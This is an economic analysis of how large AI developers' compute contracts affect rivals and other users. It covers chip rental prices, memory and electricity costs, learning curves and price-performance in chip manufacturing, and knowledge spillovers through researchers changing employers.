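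Much of the compute for rent never reaches the open market. AI developers dominate the four-to-five-year contracts, which SemiAnalysis says often cover 50 or 100 megawatts of capacity, or about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's B300-generation chips. In 2026 these developers also started to rent on shorter terms, and they renewed contracts for H100s and H200s that would otherwise have become available to the smaller buyers waiting for them. About half the cloud companies that SemiAnalysis asked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s had none available.

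Sellers could also ask for larger prepayments. The one-year prices in SemiAnalysis's table assume a 25% prepayment. For 64 H100s, a year's rent rose from about $953,000 in October 2025 to about $1.3 million in March 2026, so the prepayment rose from $238,000 to $329,000. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, but a start-up or a university group may not be able to raise it, even for a project that would easily repay it. A long contract may not be cheaper either, because some buyers pay above the current rate to secure chips for later, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports from the first results of a forward price curve.

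A long contract removes both chips and a buyer from the open market, so it does not make compute scarcer if the developer would otherwise have rented the same chips month by month. It does make the open market smaller. Suppose long contracts cover 80% of all capacity, and a new customer wants 1% of the total. That customer adds 5% to demand in the open market, and with elasticities that sum to 1, the price there rises by about 5%, compared with 1% if there were no long contracts. Buyers who rent at short notice therefore face larger price swings.

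Most of this looks like ordinary competition. The developer pays for chips that it uses, and the cloud company gets a reliable customer. SemiAnalysis adds that cloud companies borrow on good terms against long contracts, so some of the capacity might not exist without those contracts. That argument does not apply when a developer renews a contract for an old cluster, because the renewal adds no chips.

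A developer would be excluding rivals if it took chips that it did not expect to use or resell, and if doing so were profitable only because rivals got fewer. The available evidence is mixed. Some renters sublet part of their clusters, which a company trying to keep chips from its rivals would not do. SpaceX, whose subsidiary xAI competes with Anthropic and Google, rents large amounts of compute to both. But SemiAnalysis found that customers with on-demand chips refused to give them up even after prices rose, though they may only have feared that they could not get them back. Idle chips are wasted whatever the motive, and an investigator could tell the motives apart only by knowing how much each renter used its chips.

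Some locked capacity also returns to the market. Anthropic reportedly will not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX has begun offering them to other customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour. Musk disputes the wider story and says Anthropic will probably want much more compute.

### Memory, electricity and small users

The effects also reach people who don't rent AI chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most high-bandwidth memory, and they also make memory for phones, cars and games consoles. According to Epoch AI, AI demand raised memory prices in all of those industries in 2025. In December 2025 a Micron executive called the memory shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the industry.

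SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026 the contract price of DDR5, a standard memory for servers and personal computers, was heading for about five times its level a year earlier. The price of LPDDR5, a low-power type, was heading for about four times. By May the firm estimated that memory prices had risen sixfold over a year. Most of this increase may be a transfer from phone makers to memory makers, except where higher prices lead people to buy fewer phones.

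AI developers also pay for higher memory costs. In October 2026, Nebius raised its memory price by about 41%, more than it raised the price of any of its chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

Electricity works differently, because its price has little effect on how much developers use. A 1,000-watt chip uses one kilowatt-hour for each hour of work. At $0.11 a kilowatt-hour, that is less than 5% of a $2.35 hourly rent, before cooling. If the price of power doubled, the developer would pay another 11 cents an hour for each chip and would probably not switch off many. More of the reduction in use would have to come from households and ordinary businesses near the data centre.

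How much households' bills rise depends on the local grid. If a data centre adds 5% to demand in a region where the elasticities of supply and demand for power sum to 0.5, the wholesale price rises by 10%. If wholesale power makes up half of a household's bill and the utility passes on the whole increase, the bill rises by 5%. A fixed tariff would delay the increase, and a charge for new power lines would add to it. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had a total capacity of tens of gigawatts in late 2025, comparable to peak demand in New York State.

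Universities and small companies often work with a fixed budget, so higher rents mean less research. A group with $100,000 could rent about 26,000 H100-hours from Nebius at the September 2026 price, but about 22,200 at the October price, 14% fewer. Owning chips gives some protection. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports that one university in north-western China charged its own users 1.2 yuan an hour for a consumer graphics card that a commercial platform rented out at 1.92 yuan. SMM attributes the gap to different costs and subsidies. The university's users avoid the market price, but someone still has to pay to replace the cards when they wear out.

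### One developer or many users

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise in early 2026 to several causes, listing demand for Claude first. It puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and over $25 billion about a quarter later. It also lists openly available Chinese models, image and video generators, AI agents that work through many steps, and new money raised by several developers. Memory costs and delayed data centres held back supply. According to TrendForce, China's National Data Administration counted 140 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) a day by March 2026, up from 100 billion in early 2024, which is more growth than any single developer accounts for.

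A rough calculation shows how much one large customer can raise rents. From December 2026 Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, according to IT之家. At $10 to $12 per chip-hour, that would rent between 350,000 and 425,000 Blackwell chips around the clock. This is about 2% of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest chip designers had shipped by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. An extra 2% of demand raises rents by 2% if the elasticities sum to 1, and by about 7% if they sum to 0.3. The true share is larger to the extent that Blackwell chips do far more work than most older ones, and smaller to the extent that more chips ship during 2026. Either way, one contract of this size explains only a small part of a 38% rise. The effect on short-term renters could be several times larger if the developer took the chips from the open part of the market.

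Even that 2% probably overstates how much demand Anthropic added. If it had not rented those chips, many of its customers would have used another company's model, and that company would have needed chips to serve them. If six in ten customers would have switched, and serving them would have taken as much compute, the order added only 0.8% to total demand, because users would have created the other 1.2% anyway.

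A developer chooses how much compute to buy for training, since no customer is waiting for it yet. Its order for a larger training run may also lead rivals to order more chips to avoid falling behind. If rivals order one extra chip for every two the first developer adds, an order worth 2% of the market raises demand by 3%. The first developer is then responsible for more of the price rise than its own order causes directly, although its rivals also chose to compete.

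## How large chip orders lower rivals' costs later

Over a few years, large chip orders can make compute cheaper for everyone else. Chip makers get better at producing a chip as they make more of it, and can spread its design cost over more units. A bigger market also justifies more research and draws in new chip designers. The price of computing power from AI chips has fallen a lot, but it was already falling before the AI boom, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall the boom caused.

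### The learning curve

Chip makers benefit from experience mostly through a higher yield, the share of chips that work. As much as 90% of a new chip's output can be faulty, and that figure can drop below 10% as the factory gains experience, according to *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994). Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, costs about $6,400 to make, including $2,900 for memory, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The maker cannot recover the memory from a finished package that fails its tests. Epoch AI estimates that between 65% and 95% of packages pass, so each working B200 uses about $4,460 of memory at the lowest pass rate and $3,050 at the highest.

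The learning curve describes how unit cost falls as total past production grows:

c(Q) = c₁ × Q^(−b)

After Q units have been produced, the unit cost is c₁Q^(−b), where c₁ is the cost of the first unit and b sets how quickly the cost falls. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32. An order that adds 10% to total past output therefore multiplies the cost by 1.1^(−0.32), or about 0.97. If all chip makers learn equally from the order, every later chip costs about 3% less to make, including those that the buyer's rivals order.

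Few single orders are that large. A new order the size of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, which added about 2% to demand, would cut unit costs by about 0.6% but raise prices by 2% to 7% in the short run.

The learning gain outlasts the price rise, but it also shrinks. If cumulative output grows 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI computing power have, an order that adds 10% to cumulative output today will make a difference of only 4% after a year, and the cost saving will fall from 3% to 1.3%. In effect, the order brings the industry's cost reductions forward by about five weeks. The saving will apply to many more chips by then, so its total value will not shrink as fast as the percentage.

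Some suppliers also learn more than others from an AI chip order. AI chips use nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging but only a small share of its advanced logic dies, so a 10% rise in AI chip output raises the output of memory and packaging by about 9% and that of logic dies by about 1%. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips at the end of 2025, packaging 15% and logic dies 13%. If these three have a 20% learning rate and the remaining parts have none, the cost of a chip falls by about 2%, compared with 3% if every component had that learning rate and a 10% rise in output.

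### Who benefits from the experience

Irwin and Klenow studied 32 companies that made DRAM, the standard memory in computers, between 1974 and 1992. High-bandwidth memory is a stacked form of DRAM, so their evidence is closer to AI chips than its age suggests. They found an average learning rate of 20%, and estimated that a company's experience grows roughly like this:

experience = own past output + 0.3 × other companies' past output

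A company learns about three times as much from a chip it makes itself as from a chip another company makes. It learns about as much from foreign companies as from domestic ones.

The formula also gives the size of the spillover between chip makers. With n makers of equal size, an extra chip adds 1 unit to its maker's experience and 0.3 to that of each other maker. The others then receive this share of the total saving:

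0.3(n − 1) / (1 + 0.3(n − 1))

| Number of equal-sized makers | Share of the saving that other makers receive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 38% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 18 | 84% |

Three companies make most high-bandwidth memory, so over a third of the saving on it would be a spillover. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips and would keep most of the saving on logic dies and packaging. It therefore has a reason to discount the order in advance, but is under less pressure to pass on savings afterwards. In Irwin and Klenow's data, an average of 18 companies made each type of DRAM, so spillovers mattered much more in that industry.

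These estimates rest on strong assumptions. Irwin and Klenow had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices, market shares and an assumed elasticity of demand. They also warn that companies may pay for part of the apparent spillover, through joint ventures or by hiring each other's engineers.

Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimate a learning rate of about 22% for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. They also find large spillovers between countries. They suspect that equipment suppliers and buyers such as Nvidia carry knowledge from one foundry to another, but their data cannot confirm this. Companies can also stop sharing knowledge, so the spillovers are not guaranteed.

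It is less clear whether experience carries over to the next generation of chips. Irwin and Klenow found weak evidence of this in only two of seven DRAM generations, whereas Goldberg and colleagues find substantial learning across technologies within a foundry. If Irwin and Klenow's result applies to AI chips, a big order mainly makes the current generation cheaper, and much of the benefit disappears when buyers move on. According to *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another analysis of DRAM, learning is strongest early in a product's life, so the first large buyers of a new chip probably do the most to lower its cost.

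Higher volume alone may not be enough to lower costs. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on yields, and finds that companies lose some knowledge when they move a process out of the plant where they developed it. A chip maker that opens new plants to meet a surge in orders may therefore learn more slowly than the learning-curve formula predicts.

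### Design costs, research and new competitors

A chip's average cost also includes its share of the cost of designing it:

average cost = F / N + c

where F is the design cost, N the number of chips sold and c the cost of making one more. If a design costs $5 billion, it adds $2,000 to the average cost of a chip when the maker sells 2.5 million, and $1,000 when it sells 5 million.

But a lower average cost does not give the maker a reason to charge less. It has already spent the design money by the time the chips go on sale, so its most profitable price depends on c and demand. Nvidia's accounts fit this. Its operating expenses, which include research, fell from 10.2% of revenue to 7.9% in the year to October 2026, while its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose slightly from 73.4% to 74.8%. Spreading fixed costs over more sales raised Nvidia's profits, with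 no sign that buyers received the saving.

Rivals are more likely to gain from the extra research that a larger market pays for. For example, a project that cost $2 billion and earned the seller another $500 per chip would break even at 4 million chips. Epoch AI's cost estimate assumes Nvidia will ship 4.5 to 5.0 million Blackwell chips, so the project would go ahead for Blackwell but not for a chip that sells 1 million units. Nvidia's operating expenses rose from $5.8 billion to $9.2 billion a quarter over the same year, although its accounts do not show how much of the increase came from AI orders.

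High margins also attract competitors. Google has long designed its own AI chip, the TPU, and in 2026 it began supplying TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that Broadcom, which supplies the chips, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026.

However, competing designs still need the same memory and packaging. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). These contracts give memory makers a good reason to expand, but leave less memory for other chip designers until new factories open.

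### How fast compute has become cheaper

Epoch AI has estimated price-performance, the computing performance that a dollar buys, for the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025:

price-performance = total performance of the chips sold / total spending on them

The series covers 24 types of chip and adjusts for inflation. It multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip does not score higher just because it uses less precise numbers.

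Price-performance grew by about 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which doubles it every 1.7 years. It grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. The table uses Epoch AI's figures to compare spending before and after the switch. The GB200 and GB300 are Blackwell chips, and the H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China.

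| Chip | Performance per dollar, late 2025 (H100 = 1) | Share of spending, first quarter of 2024 | Share of spending, last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 72% | 1% |
| H20 | 0.32 (last sold in the third quarter) | 8% | 0% |
| GB200 | 1.76 | 0% | 26% |
| GB300 | 2.33 | 0% | 53% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 0% | 3% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | Under 1% | 2% |
| Others | 2.42 | 20% | 15% |

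Most of the gain therefore came from new generations of chips. By late 2025, about $11,000 spent on GB300s bought as much peak performance as a $26,000 H100. A rival that waited could buy the same peak performance for less than half the price, though it went without the chips in the meantime.

Epoch AI's price series cannot show much learning on existing chips, because it keeps one price for each chip over time, except for the H100 and H200. It also uses purchase prices, so it does not capture the rise in rental prices in 2026. A rival that rents chips may see no benefit from better price-performance until cloud companies have enough chips to compete for customers.

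Other limits could push the result either way. The prices exclude the server, the building and the electricity. Peak speed is also a poor guide to some uses. Another Epoch AI analysis found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The series may therefore understate recent gains for developers that mostly run models for customers. It also counts chips when they are sold, so it includes some that were still waiting for a data centre.

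### How much sellers keep

Epoch AI's cost estimate implies a gross margin of about 80% on the B200, and so a price of about $32,000. If learning cuts the chip's production cost by 3%, or $192, and Nvidia lowers the price by the same amount, buyers pay only 0.6% less. If Nvidia instead keeps its margin at 80%, the price falls by $960, but $768 of that comes out of its profit. While Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, it has little reason to cut the price. Its actual margin is probably below 80%, because it sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems with lower margins.

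The H100 shows that a chip's price can fall without a large fall in its production cost. Epoch AI puts its price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. SemiAnalysis put its gross margin above 85%, so it cost less than $4,500 to make. Even a 20% fall in that cost would save under $900, so most of the $4,000 price cut must have come from Nvidia's margin, which makes it mainly a transfer from Nvidia to its customers.

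Nvidia expects its overall gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). That could mean prices about 12% lower at unchanged production costs, or production costs about 13% higher at unchanged prices. Higher costs are more likely, given the rise in memory prices, and in that case the lower margin would not save rivals any money.

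### Would prices have fallen anyway?

Performance per dollar may have improved faster since 2023 than before the boom, but the comparison is fragile. According to Epoch AI, it has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which is about 32% a year. The fitted trend since 2023 is 49% a year, but between the first and last quarters of that newer series, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, or only about 40% a year. The fitted trend is steeper because it uses every quarter, not just the first and last. Epoch AI also sees the Blackwell chips as a continuation of the older trend.

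The result reverses if the baseline is the period from 2016 to 2022. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, did 17 times as much computation per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, an improvement of about 60% a year. Progress during the boom was slower than that.

Neither baseline shows what would have happened without demand from AI. AI developers were already buying chips in the 2010s, and chip makers had other large markets. Progress might also have slowed anyway, since chip designers have used up most of the easy gains from less precise arithmetic. The boom may, however, have delayed price cuts at first. Quarterly spending on H100s and H200s rose more than twelvefold between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, while the price fell only from $30,000 to $28,000.

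Studies of learning curves have a similar problem. If an industry's total output doubles every year and its unit cost falls by 20% a year, the learning rate appears to be 20%. But if unrelated inventions would have cut the cost by 10% a year anyway, the growth in output explains a fall of only about 11%. Causation can also run the other way, because cheaper products sell more. Solar panels are the best-known example outside the chip industry. Their costs have fallen for decades while output grew, but it is impossible to tell from that pattern alone how much of the fall came from higher demand.

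Irwin and Klenow discuss a study by Gruber that found no significant learning in DRAM after allowing for current output and the passage of time. Their own estimates from industry-wide prices held up when they allowed for time. They also note that falling prices can reflect growing competition, since one company usually introduced a new type of DRAM and later often faced as many as 20 competitors.

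Extra orders probably lower production costs, but the evidence does not support crediting AI demand with the whole 49%. Any single developer's share is much smaller still. A developer's rivals may well save less on manufacturing later than the extra they paid while chips were scarce, unless its order also helped bring a better chip to market sooner.

### Access and performance

Cheaper compute can help a developer's rivals without helping them catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which also helps the leaders. In their model,

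performance = A(H × spending)

where H is the number of operations a dollar buys and A describes how well algorithms turn operations into performance. Better algorithms, which also lower costs, raise A.

Suppose a model's performance rises by one point each time its developer doubles the compute used to train it. A leader spends $1.6 billion and a rival $100 million, so the leader is four points ahead. If their spending stays the same, both gain a point each time compute per dollar doubles, and the gap remains four points. The rival reaches the leader's original level after four doublings, which take almost seven years if compute per dollar grows 49% a year and ten years if it grows 32%, but by then the leader has also gained four points.

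In practice, leaders' training costs also grow about 3.5-fold a year, which adds 1.8 points, while a 49% annual improvement in hardware adds about 0.6. A rival with a fixed budget gains only the 0.6 points from hardware, so it falls further behind even though its own models improve.

According to Pilz and colleagues, the rival gains more from cheaper compute if extra performance stops being useful beyond some point, because the leader then gains little and the rival catches up. In markets where customers want only the best product, even a small lead can let the leader keep most of the profit. Pilz and colleagues give algorithmic trading as an example. A rival there could get cheaper chips without earning any more.

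Leaders that design their own chips have a further advantage. A dollar that Google spends on a TPU v6e buys about 2.5 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on a GB300. Most of the gap comes from margins, because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its suppliers and Nvidia's at what customers pay. If Nvidia's margin is 80%, a Blackwell chip priced at its production cost would offer about five times as much performance per dollar as it does now, which is more than the TPU offers. Developers that buy from Nvidia cannot get that price, and they do not benefit from Google's saving unless Google sells TPUs cheaply.

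The largest buyers gain most in dollars, since a 3% price cut saves $30 million on a $1 billion order and $300,000 on a $10 million one. Smaller developers gain more in what they can build, because the lower price can bring a type of model within their budget for the first time. Their position relative to the leaders probably improves only where extra performance no longer matters much.

The access effect can also spread dangerous capabilities. Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to be the first to build models with such capabilities, such as finding security flaws to exploit, and others to catch up as compute gets cheaper. Governments and leading developers can use the delay to prepare defences. In the example above, the delay is ten years at the long-run pace of improvement and under seven at the pace of 2023 to 2025. Better algorithms would shorten both.

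## What rivals gain when staff move

Better algorithms reach rivals partly through the people who worked on them. When developers compete for researchers, each has to pay more to keep its own staff, which is mostly a transfer to the researchers. A researcher who moves to another developer brings knowledge that her new employer did not pay to produce, and this can save real resources.

Suppose 2,000 people in the world know how to train a frontier model, and a developer decides to hire 50 more of them, which raises demand by 2.5%. Supply hardly responds at first because people take years to gain this experience. If the elasticities of supply and demand sum to 0.5, pay rises by 5%. A rival that employs 400 such researchers at $600,000 each then pays another $12 million a year for the same work.

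Two of the developer's researchers later join the rival. They know which of the developer's experiments failed, so the rival skips tests that would have cost it $30 million in compute. If pay is still 5% higher, the rival is $18 million better off that year. Society is $30 million better off, because somebody else can use the compute. The developer may lose sales to the stronger rival, but that is business stealing rather than a loss to society. Society would lose if the developer ran fewer experiments because it expected rivals to get the results.

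The 50 new hires also bring knowledge with them. If ten came from the rival, the rival pays more for its remaining staff and loses part of its lead.

### Paying a researcher to stay

Knowledge is expensive to produce but almost free to copy, so once a developer finds a training method that works, society gains most if every developer uses it. But a company that expects to give its results away has little reason to pay for the experiments. Selling the method is difficult, because a buyer cannot tell what it is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to buy. A rival can avoid that problem by hiring someone who knows the method.

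The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that legal protection could never make information entirely its owner's property, and that staff who change jobs help to spread it. *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel* (Pakes and Nitzan, 1982) starts from this passage and works out how an employer should respond. In its model, a firm hires a researcher to develop its idea. By the time the work is finished, she knows as much about the idea as the managers, and can take it to a competitor or start a rival firm. Her employer can offer her a starting salary and a bonus that she gets only if she stays.

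Suppose the finished idea earns 100 if she stays. The table shows two possible results if she leaves, with all amounts on top of her ordinary salary.

| | She stays | She leaves and total profit falls | She leaves and total profit rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old employer earns | 100 | 30 | 80 |
| New firm earns | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 120 |
| Old employer's loss | | 70 | 20 |

If leaving would cut total profit to 60, the most she can get from the new firm is 30. Her employer can offer a bonus of slightly more than 30 and keep nearly 70, rather than the 30 it would earn if she left. If leaving would raise total profit to 120, the new firm can offer her up to 40, but her employer would lose only 20, so it won't outbid the new firm and she leaves.

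In general, a researcher leaves only when the new firm's gain exceeds her old employer's loss. Her employer can offer her a share of the profit without knowing in advance how valuable her idea will be. A 30% share is worth 30 if the idea earns 100 and 3 if it earns 10, so it rises and falls with what a competitor would offer her. Pakes and Nitzan think this is why semiconductor firms rewarded valuable staff more with stock options than with high salaries.

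A bonus that keeps an employee from leaving may suit her and her employer but not society. If her departure would cut total profit from 100 to 60, some of the lost 40 would go to customers, because two competing firms charge less than one. If customers would gain 50, society would be better off by 10 if she left, but the bonus prevents this.

Pakes and Nitzan give two main reasons why total profit might rise instead. First, other companies may be close to the same idea, in which case the new firm can take sales from them. If the extra 20 in the example came out of those companies' profits, society would gain nothing. Second, the research may have produced another discovery that the old employer is badly placed to use, and then the extra 20 is a real gain. They expect departures to be common where starting a firm is cheap and outsiders are likely to enter the business anyway. The semiconductor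 industry fitted both conditions, and its historians often begin with a family tree of companies whose founders had left other companies in the tree.

### Lower pay in return for learning

A researcher who expects to learn something valuable may accept a lower starting salary. Suppose her ordinary pay is 20 a period, and the idea she is developing has an even chance of earning 100 or nothing. The firm promises a bonus of 30 in the second period if the idea succeeds, which is worth 15 on average. She will then accept 5 in the first period, because 5 + 20 + 15 comes to 40, the same as two periods of ordinary pay. The firm expects to earn 50 from the idea and to spend 5 on her starting pay and 15 on the bonus, which leaves 30. It would make the same 30 if she could not leave and it paid her 20 for the development work.

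The firm does even better when her leaving would raise total profit. She has an even chance of a job worth an extra 40, or 20 on average, so she will work for nothing in the first period. The firm expects to make 40, half of the 80 it earns if the idea succeeds and she leaves. That is 10 more than if she could never leave. Pakes and Nitzan conclude that, other things equal, an employer should prefer an industry where researchers can easily set up on their own.

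In both examples the researcher pays for what she learns by accepting a lower starting salary. This compensates her employer for the knowledge she may take away, so there is no spillover to the new firm. A spillover does occur if starting pay cannot fall far enough. If her ordinary pay were 10, the first example would require a starting salary of −5. The firm cannot pay less than zero, so she expects 25 over the two periods instead of 20, and the firm makes 35 instead of 40.

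Lower profits do not necessarily mean less research. When the starting salary is zero, the researcher already expects to earn more than her ordinary pay, so the firm can hire somebody better without raising the salary. Its only extra cost is a share of the larger profits that a better researcher brings in. Pakes and Nitzan show that the firm may then hire more skilled people than it would if nobody could leave, so stronger protection against departures does not always lead to more research.

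The argument is weaker when many people know the same thing. If four researchers could each get 30 by being the first to leave, keeping all four would cost 120, which is more than the idea earns. Pakes and Nitzan extend their result to several researchers only where the researchers' combined gains from leaving are less than the firm's loss. They add that most people on a research project learn little that a competitor would pay for. That may be less true of large AI teams, whose members often share one codebase and see the results of one another's experiments.

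The model also assumes that researchers care only about money and that the firm is honest about the idea's prospects. A researcher who disagrees with how the company is run may leave however large the bonus.

The evidence on junior pay does not show that researchers accept lower salaries in order to learn. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher at DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, earns between $100,000 and $200,000 a year, including two extra months of salary. Early-career pay at OpenAI and Anthropic is about twice as high, even after adjusting for the cost of living. If the wish to learn were the main influence on pay, the developers with the most to teach would pay the least. However, these figures do not rule out a discount for learning, because a junior researcher at OpenAI might have earned even more at a trading firm. Employers could also pay much less than these salaries before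 reaching any legal minimum.

### Evidence from IT workers

Most of the evidence comes from information technology in general. In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. They argue that this helps innovation by moving people and resources quickly to the firms with the best ideas. A good engineer is worth more at a company with a good product, so rivals can benefit even if no secrets leak, and the rate of job changes therefore cannot show how much knowledge the movers carried.

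In *Job Hopping, Information Technology Spillovers, and Productivity Growth* (2014), Prasanna Tambe and Lorin Hitt estimated how much firms gain from other companies' IT investments when they hire those companies' IT workers. They linked data on employers to the employment histories of several hundred thousand American IT workers, taken from an online résumé database. According to Brookings, a think tank, the histories covered as much as a sixth of the country's IT workforce over 20 years. Firms became more productive when they hired IT workers from companies that had invested heavily in IT. Over two decades, these spillovers contributed 20% to 30% as much to productivity growth as firms' own IT investments did.

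Tambe and Hitt also found that the effect was specific to IT workers. Hiring accountants from the same companies did not have a similar effect, as it should have if firms that exchange staff were simply alike in some way that made them all productive. The benefit of being near other IT-intensive firms came mostly from workers who changed jobs within the region. Wu, Jin and Hitt later found, in *Are All Spillovers Created Equal?* (2018), that firms gain more from IT workers who come from a varied network of companies, and that variety brings little benefit for other staff.

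None of this evidence shows how much of the gain went to the workers. A firm that hires better-informed staff may produce more and also pay them more, and the firm benefits for free only to the extent that the value of the extra output exceeds the extra pay.

### Evidence from AI workers

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, applied the same approach to AI staff. They searched about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 for terms such as "deep learning" and found about 1.2 million AI workers. They traced these workers' moves into 3,502 public companies, of which 2,189 had hired at least one AI worker from elsewhere.

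For each company they calculated an "AI pool", the average share of AI workers at the firms it had hired from, weighted by the number of hires from each:

AI pool = sum over source firms of (AI workers / all workers at the source firm) × (share of the company's AI hires that came from there)

If a bank hires three AI workers from a firm where 10% of staff do AI work and one from a firm where 2% do, its AI pool is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2%, or 8%. Wang and colleagues tested whether companies with larger AI pools had higher sales, controlling for their capital, materials and numbers of AI and other workers.

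Wang and colleagues found that a company with twice the AI pool sold only about 0.35% more (an elasticity of 0.005), which is $35 million for a company with $10 billion in sales. When they also accounted for hires of other IT workers, the elasticity fell to 0.002, or $14 million in extra sales for the same company. The matching estimate for IT workers was 0.005.

Their main result, that AI spillovers are two to three times as large as those from traditional IT, depends on an adjustment for scale. Earlier studies put the effect of IT hiring at 2% to 3%, against 0.5% for AI, but IT workers made up about 2% of the workforce and AI workers only about 0.2%. Dividing each effect by that group's share of the workforce gives 1 to 1.5 for IT and 2.5 for AI. AI workers may well have a large effect per head, but a company's total gain from hiring them is still small.

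The hires may not have caused the extra sales, because companies that were already well run may find it easier to recruit from AI-intensive firms. The main estimates compare companies within an industry and do not follow changes inside each company, so they cannot rule this out. Wang and colleagues try to address this with two sources of variation that the hiring company does not control. One is how strictly the states its hires came from enforce non-compete agreements, which bar staff from joining a competitor for a time after they leave. The other is the hiring pattern of the source firms. Both give positive estimates, of 0.007 and 0.008, but Wang and colleagues rely only on the sign and accept that the evidence of causation is inconclusive.

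Wang and colleagues also found that companies gained when they recruited from firms with flat management structures or firms that ran many quick product experiments. Once the analysis included either trait, the source firm's share of AI workers no longer made a detectable difference. When it included both, only flatness still made a detectable difference. They conclude that such firms produce generalists who can adapt what they know to a new employer.

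The paper defines flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of management levels. By that measure, a company with 12,000 staff and 12 levels scores 1,000, while a start-up with 60 staff and three levels scores 20. Large companies will nearly always look flatter, so the result may partly mean that firms gain by hiring from large companies.

Hires from flat or experimental firms also got bigger pay rises when they moved. This supports the idea that they bring something valuable, but it also means they keep part of its value. The study's sales figures do not subtract that extra pay. The study also does not measure what the old employers lost, or how much of the extra sales came from competitors, so it cannot give the social return.

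### Frontier developers

According to press reports cited by Wang and colleagues, Meta offered leading AI researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million in 2025. Offers that large suggest that Meta expected at least as much value from each researcher's ability, knowledge or both. If several developers bid for a researcher, the price should rise until the winner gains little. The researcher then receives most of the value, and her old employer gets nothing from the move, though it may have gained earlier by paying her less. The old employer's incentive to do research can therefore fall even when the rival pays full price for what it learns.

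Employers may also find it hard to match an outside offer for one person. Colleagues who hear about a $200 million package are likely to ask for more, so matching it could cost several times that amount. A developer may therefore let a researcher go even though she was worth more to it than to the rival. This cannot happen in Pakes and Nitzan's model, which has only one researcher and a contract designed for her.

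Hiring people does not guarantee that a company absorbs what they know. In October 2025, a few months after those offers, Meta cut more than 600 jobs in its AI division. Epoch AI thinks hiring can do only so much for developers with little compute. Even if such a developer learned at once how a new model worked, it would still need perhaps three months to train its own. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that what they learned from rivals has not allowed them to skip the experiments. Researchers do move from leading developers to smaller ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI. But the movement of researchers from China favours the leading developers, because most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

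Some researchers leave to found a competitor, as a group of senior OpenAI staff did when they started Anthropic in 2021. In Pakes and Nitzan's terms, a founder weighs what the new company would earn, minus set-up costs, against the bonus for staying. Setting up has become much more expensive, since training costs that grow 3.5-fold a year multiply about 500 times in five years. Founders now need investors who will pay for huge amounts of compute before there is a product to sell, whereas researchers who join an existing rival can use its compute. This suggests that more knowledge should now move between established developers and less into new ones, although investors' enthusiasm for AI start-ups makes founding one easier.

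### Non-competes and trade secrets

A non-compete lowers the value of a researcher's outside offers. In the example where total profit would fall to 60, her employer could keep her without paying the bonus of 30. If she understood this when she took the job, she would have asked for a higher starting salary, so the clause would mainly change when she gets paid. In the example where total profit would rise to 120, the clause lets her employer charge the new firm for releasing her. Any price between 20 and 40 leaves neither firm worse off, and the old employer receives something for the knowledge that leaves with her. If the firms cannot agree, she stays and the extra 20 in profit is lost.

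Economists disagree about how much weight to give each outcome, and the law varies from place to place. California does not enforce non-competes against employees. Wang and colleagues, citing Fallick and colleagues, credit this ban with raising mobility in the state's IT industry and helping Silicon Valley to form. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban on most non-competes, but a federal court in Texas set it aside that August, before it took effect. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025, which left the matter to the states.

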